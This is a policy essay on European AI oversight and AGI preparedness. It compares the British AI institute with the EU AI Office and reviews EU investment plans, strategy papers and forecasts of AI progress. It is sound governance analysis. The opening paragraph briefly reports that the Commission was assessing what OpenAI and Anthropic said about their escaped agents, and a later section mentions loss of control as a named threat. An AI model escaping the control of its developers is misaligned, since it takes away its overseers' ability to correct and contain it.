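These differences suggest that an institution with only expertise achieves more than one with only power, and the evidence so far mostly supports this. The British institute cannot fine anyone, but it has found flaws in time for companies to fix them and written software that other governments use. The Commission can levy large fines, yet by early December it was still assessing what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their escaped agents. More engineers could have helped it ask sharper questions and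 check the replies.

The comparison is unfair to the AI Office in some ways. The office has had enforcement powers for only four months, while the institute has been operating for three years. The office's safety unit is small but includes capable researchers, so the office has expertise as well as power. The institute's influence also comes partly from the AI Office. The Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators, which gives companies that have to satisfy the office another reason to let outsiders test their models.

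A more fundamental objection is that the institute's successes come from cases in which the company wanted the same thing. An AI company is usually glad to have experts find a security flaw for free. It would be much less glad to hear that a model it had spent billions on was too dangerous to sell. The institute could then only advise ministers, who have no power to stop the release either. In such cases the claim is wrong, because a modest regulator with the right to suspend sales would be more useful than an excellent laboratory whose report the company can ignore. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a call for a British regulator that could demand access to models and set conditions for their release.

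Expertise is still the better place to start because a government can acquire it sooner. Britain had a team of researchers within months of deciding to hire one, while the Commission waited more than five years after proposing the AI Act for its first powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A government that hires experts first can use them while it debates the law, and they can help write it. The danger is that ministers start to treat a respected institute as a substitute for legislation, and the British government has been promising an AI law since 2024.

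## European plans for AGI in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected this "already next year". Negele and colleagues quote the remark as evidence that senior European politicians had begun to talk openly about human-level AI. In 2017 the head of the Commission's digital department had thought regulating such systems was too speculative.

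The Commission had already mentioned AGI in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. It expected the next generation of leading models to bring a leap towards AGI that could match people on complex and varied tasks. Von der Leyen gave no test for "human reasoning", so nobody can say whether her forecast came true. But an institution that expects human-level AI within a year or two needs some idea of how it would respond.

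### What the 2025 plans pay for

The Commission responded mostly with investment. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion over five years. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, puts the public share at €50 billion, while Negele and colleagues found only about €7 billion in new public money. On either figure, most of the €200 billion has to come from private investors, who may prefer to invest elsewhere.

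The largest projects are the AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The original plan was for three to five by 2027 or 2028. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, whereas OpenAI alone expected to own well over a million by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for at least €20 billion from investors, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026).

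The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, aims to get people to use AI. Only 13.5% of EU businesses did so at the time. The Commission set aside around €1 billion from existing programmes for projects such as screening centres for cancer and heart disease, a drug discovery competition and AI-powered robots. It wanted companies to follow an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. For defence, it planned command and control software and secure computing centres where armed forces could train their own models. It also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to help European developers build leading models, partly through competitions whose winners get free time on EU supercomputers.

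Risk is a small part of these plans. In the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission asked companies to weigh AI's risks as well as its benefits, promised that advanced models for the space industry would have safety built in, and noted that terrorists and criminals were using AI more. It also reported an expectation that leading models could give a country military superiority. The action plan's measures on regulation were mainly meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission could fairly reply that the Act already dealt with dangerous models, and that the Code of Practice was almost finished when the action plan came out.

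The strategy includes an AI Observatory, which will develop indicators and monitor AI's progress, impact and future trends. It would be more useful for oversight than its predecessor, AI Watch, if the Commission also told it to track what the most capable models can do.

### Three tests of preparedness

In December 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a study of whether Europe was ready for AGI. Negele and colleagues thought AGI was plausible enough to plan for, but did not claim it was likely by any particular date. They judged Europe's preparation by its strategic awareness, competitive position and leverage, and the robustness of its policies.

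Strategic awareness means knowing what leading models can do, how they might affect society and security, and where rival countries stand. The AI Office was too small to provide this for the EU's own institutions, let alone for 27 governments. Negele and colleagues considered this weakness easier to fix than most, because they thought Europe had enough experts but lacked the political will to bring them into government. That seems a little optimistic, since by their own figures only about 8% of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022, and the AI Office has struggled to fill important posts.

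Europe's competitive position was weak on nearly every measure. Its best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and its start-ups received about 6% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. The EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75% in the United States and 14% in China, although the data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Approval for a new data centre took about 48 months on average.

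The EU has some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so in theory Europe could threaten to withhold them if it lost access to AI models. But ASML depends on American technology and staff, national governments control most export decisions, and Europe relies on the United States for its defence. Access to the single market is easier to use as leverage. The market accounts for about 17% of the world economy, and companies that spend billions on training need customers there. The AI Act's harshest penalties also rely on companies needing European customers.

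The main policy problem was integration. Several Commission departments ran separate AI programmes that depended on one another, and EU decisions on taxes and long-term budgets need unanimity. In 2022 Hungary used that rule to hold up €18 billion of aid for Ukraine. In another example from the study, the Commission announced its Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025, and a month later a Franco-German summit announced a different project with the same name.

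### A report on the model of Draghi's

The study's only recommendation is that the Commission president order an "AGI Preparedness Report". It would be modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Negele and colleagues want a lead author of similar standing and independence, with six months to do the work, a small team that includes technical AI researchers, and permission to pay several times the normal EU salary. The lead author would then present the report to the European Council.

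The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on foreign suppliers, prepare its institutions and society, and help keep the world stable. Its detailed questions about oversight include whether the AI Office should have its own strategic awareness team, what evidence should trigger faster decisions (for example, a model that can work alone on month-long tasks), and what the EU would do if AGI arrived very quickly.

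One objection to another report is that the EU already has plenty. A year after the Draghi report came out, EU institutions and governments had fully carried out 43 of its 383 recommendations, or about 11%. Negele and colleagues reply that the EU may have time for only a few big decisions, and that spending hundreds of billions of euros on the wrong data centres would be far worse than waiting six months. They also argue that AGI would affect so many policy areas that separate plans would conflict.

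This is a good argument for studying gigafactories before building them. It is a less convincing reason to delay work on strategic awareness, because the study had already found the gap and filling it would cost little. The Commission could hire 20 analysts without waiting for the report, and their work would improve it.

### The 2030 to 2040 window after a year of faster progress

The study is a narrative review, so its authors chose and weighed about 300 sources by judgement, and a different team could have chosen others. For the core review they read only English-language publications, a real limitation because most European governments write policy in other languages. Some of the forecasts came from heads of AI companies, who, as the authors point out, have a commercial interest in optimism. Others dated from 2022 and 2023, before much of the progress they were forecasting.

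Negele and colleagues concluded from this evidence that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a non-trivial chance of it emerging earlier. The evidence included METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, they expected models to manage month-long tasks by 2031.

The trend has since become much steeper. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 5.9 times as long, so reaching it would take about 2.6 doublings. At the new rate, models would reach month-long tasks in just over nine months, around the end of August 2027, more than three years before the study's date.

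Month-long software tasks are only one part of the work AGI would have to do. Models are still weaker at tasks whose results a computer can't check, and nobody knows how long that will last. So the events of the past year make the early part of the window, and dates before 2030, look more likely, but they are weaker evidence about the late part. A government that plans for the middle of the window, 2035, now runs a considerable risk of being late. Even the gigafactories may open after the models they were meant to compete with are out of date.

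### Three documents of 2026

In April 2026 the AI Office held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, with more than 100 members from AI developers, investors, universities, think tanks and national governments. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), which accompanied the forum's report in July, says the next one or two years could be decisive. The experts considered computing power and the energy to run it to be the most urgent priorities. They thought weaker models were an imperfect substitute for the leading ones, and suggested working with trusted countries that face the same problem.

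The AI Office's summary contains little about oversight. It lists regulatory strength among Europe's sources of leverage and reports the experts' view that EU institutions need the capacity and structures to act quickly. The AI Office was collecting advice on how to build leading European models, which it would then have to supervise, and some of that advice came from developers it may later have to investigate.

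Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* independently of the Commission and took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. "Transformative AI" is a looser term than AGI for AI whose effects could rival those of the industrial revolution. The contributors include Margrethe Vestager, the former head of EU competition policy, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto. Contributors did not have to agree with everything in the paper, which may explain why Acemoglu took part despite his estimate, cited by Negele and colleagues, that AI will add only 1.1–1.6% to economic output over ten years.

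This document discusses long-term risk more openly than the other two. Schnitzer and colleagues name loss of control as a threat to Europe, alongside AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. Their three main themes are safety, access to leading models, and economic strength. They focus on guaranteed access to foreign models because they think a successful European project would be extremely expensive. They chose not to cover military AI, so their strategy has the same gap as the AI Act.

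The third document is a blueprint for industrial AI by Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP and now the Commission's special envoy for the subject. He was due to report in March 2027 but delivered his recommendations on 30 November 2026 because AI was advancing so fast. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish news report, describes his view that Europe is far behind in developing AI but can still gain much from using it if it acts within 12 to 18 months.

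Snabe's ten initiatives include preventive healthcare, robotics, defence systems and European models for research and cybersecurity. Snabe also proposes reforms of taxation and the welfare state, according to Gaveas (2026) in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. One initiative is about governance and, according to The News International, aims for choice, auditability and human agency.

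He also wants AI models to be certified, which could matter more for oversight than the governance initiative. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists certification with simpler rules, data sharing and finance as a way to speed up progress, and Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that Snabe wants certification to be faster. A certificate that required tests for dangerous capabilities would be close to a licence, and would need the kind of engineers the AI Office is short of. A quick certificate that a model is reliable enough for a hospital would help the hospital but do little about long-term risk.

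| | Expert Forum report | Transformative AI strategy | Industrial AI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Written by | AI Office, from the views of over 100 experts | Independent experts | The Commission's special envoy |
| Written for | The Commission and member states | Senior policymakers and their staff | The Commission president and industry |
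| Main aim | Build leading AI in Europe and secure access to it | Guaranteed access to leading AI | Faster use of AI in six sectors |
| Oversight and safety | More capacity in institutions; regulation as leverage | Safety as a main theme; loss of control named as a threat | Auditability, human agency, certification |
| Legal weight | None; not the Commission's official position | None | None; under review by the Commission |

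None of the three is binding, but they differ in how easily they can influence policy. The AI Office has promised to rank the forum's recommendations and work on carrying them out, and Snabe reports directly to von der Leyen. Schnitzer and colleagues can rely only on their reputations and arguments, and their document covers loss of control most extensively.

### A target for computing power

The independent strategy and the blueprint both aim for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030. Stanciuc (2026) reports the strategy's target in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, and Snabe set the same target 11 weeks later. B.T. gives Europe's current share as under 5%.

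Tripling Europe's share of the world's capacity is harder than tripling its capacity, because other countries are building too. If the world's capacity doubled every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it would grow 16-fold. Europe's would have to grow 48-fold to triple its share, which means multiplying by about 2.6 each year. A planned EU law on cloud computing and AI aims only to triple the number of data centres in five to seven years.

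More computing power in Europe would help with oversight, because a company that trained its models there would have its machines and some of its staff within reach of European courts. EU officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas. But the target could also weaken oversight, because a government competing for data centres may be tempted to offer lighter rules. The EU could guard against this by making access for inspectors a condition of public money for gigafactories.

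### The case against planning around AGI

*Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argues that Europe has more to gain from using AI than from developing it. A lead in development doesn't last, because computing becomes more efficient and rivals can copy the leader. China's DeepSeek reportedly built its success in early 2025 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A European company will also break rules if that is profitable, so the EU should enforce its laws evenly on all companies. It should buy only as much computing power as it needs to survive a disruption.

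PISM doubts that scaling up existing methods will lead to AGI. In a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Europe is also badly placed to compete at scaling. From 2013 to 2023, American AI companies raised about $486 billion of private capital, compared with about $76 billion for EU companies. A single gigafactory could use as much electricity as several million households, which might mean burning more imported American gas, and it would need chips from Taiwan. PISM prefers models specialised for particular industries, with measurable targets and deadlines.

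These are strong arguments against trying to match American spending, but weaker ones against planning for AGI, because Europe could have to live with AGI that somebody else has built. Negele and colleagues left open whether Europe should build leading models, and Schnitzer and colleagues focused mostly on access to foreign ones. Planning would also cost far less. If an AGI Preparedness Report cost €10 million, the €30 billion that the gigafactories are meant to attract would be 3,000 times as much. Someone who thinks AGI is improbable has good reason to oppose spending on the gigafactories but little reason to oppose paying for the report.

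The survey result doesn't settle the timing either, because respondents were asked about scaling current approaches, and developers keep changing theirs. Since 2024 they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. According to the AI Office's experts, leading models still struggled with simple tasks about three years earlier, and existing tests are now almost too easy to measure their abilities. Researchers as a group have also repeatedly underestimated near-term progress.

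Bruegel's point about temporary leads depends on how fast the leaders improve. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 6 to 12 months behind can handle tasks only a third to a tenth as long as the leading models can. That may be good enough for a factory, but a bank using such a model to defend itself against attackers with the latest one would be at a serious disadvantage.

A strategy based on adoption also assumes that Europe can keep buying the best models. The Biden administration's export rules, since revoked, would have limited sales of advanced chips to 18 EU member states, and in 2026 the White House at times decided which foreigners could use or test new American models. Bruegel recommends open-source AI and some spare computing capacity as protection against losing access. Both would help, though an open-source model that lags behind the best one has the weakness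 described above.

On oversight, Bruegel makes a more radical proposal than the AI Office's experts or Snabe. It suggests moving enforcement of digital law out of the Commission to make it independent. This would address the AI Office's main institutional weakness and would be worth doing whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never.

### What the institutions have taken up

The funding proposals have made the most progress. Besides the call for gigafactories, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund in late November 2026, which EUbusiness describes as a response to Europe's gap in technology investment. The RAND Europe study and the Expert Forum both cited lack of capital as a problem. The fund is part of a proposed law on quantum technology, so Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it. The AI Office is using the forum's advice to shape the Frontier AI Initiative and has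 promised to publish updates.

The Commission is reviewing Snabe's blueprint and has not adopted the 15% target. The public can comment on the blueprint until 22 January 2027. The blueprint partly meets PISM's request for sector-specific plans with deadlines, since each of its initiatives has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. Bruegel's idea of independent enforcement has had no visible effect, and in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission more to enforce.

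Von der Leyen does not appear to have ordered an AGI Preparedness Report. Snabe's assignment had some of the features that Negele and colleagues wanted, including a well-known author, a direct line to the president and a short deadline, but it covered industry. If von der Leyen ordered the report in January 2027 and the author took six months, it would arrive in July, about a month before METR's trend reaches month-long tasks.
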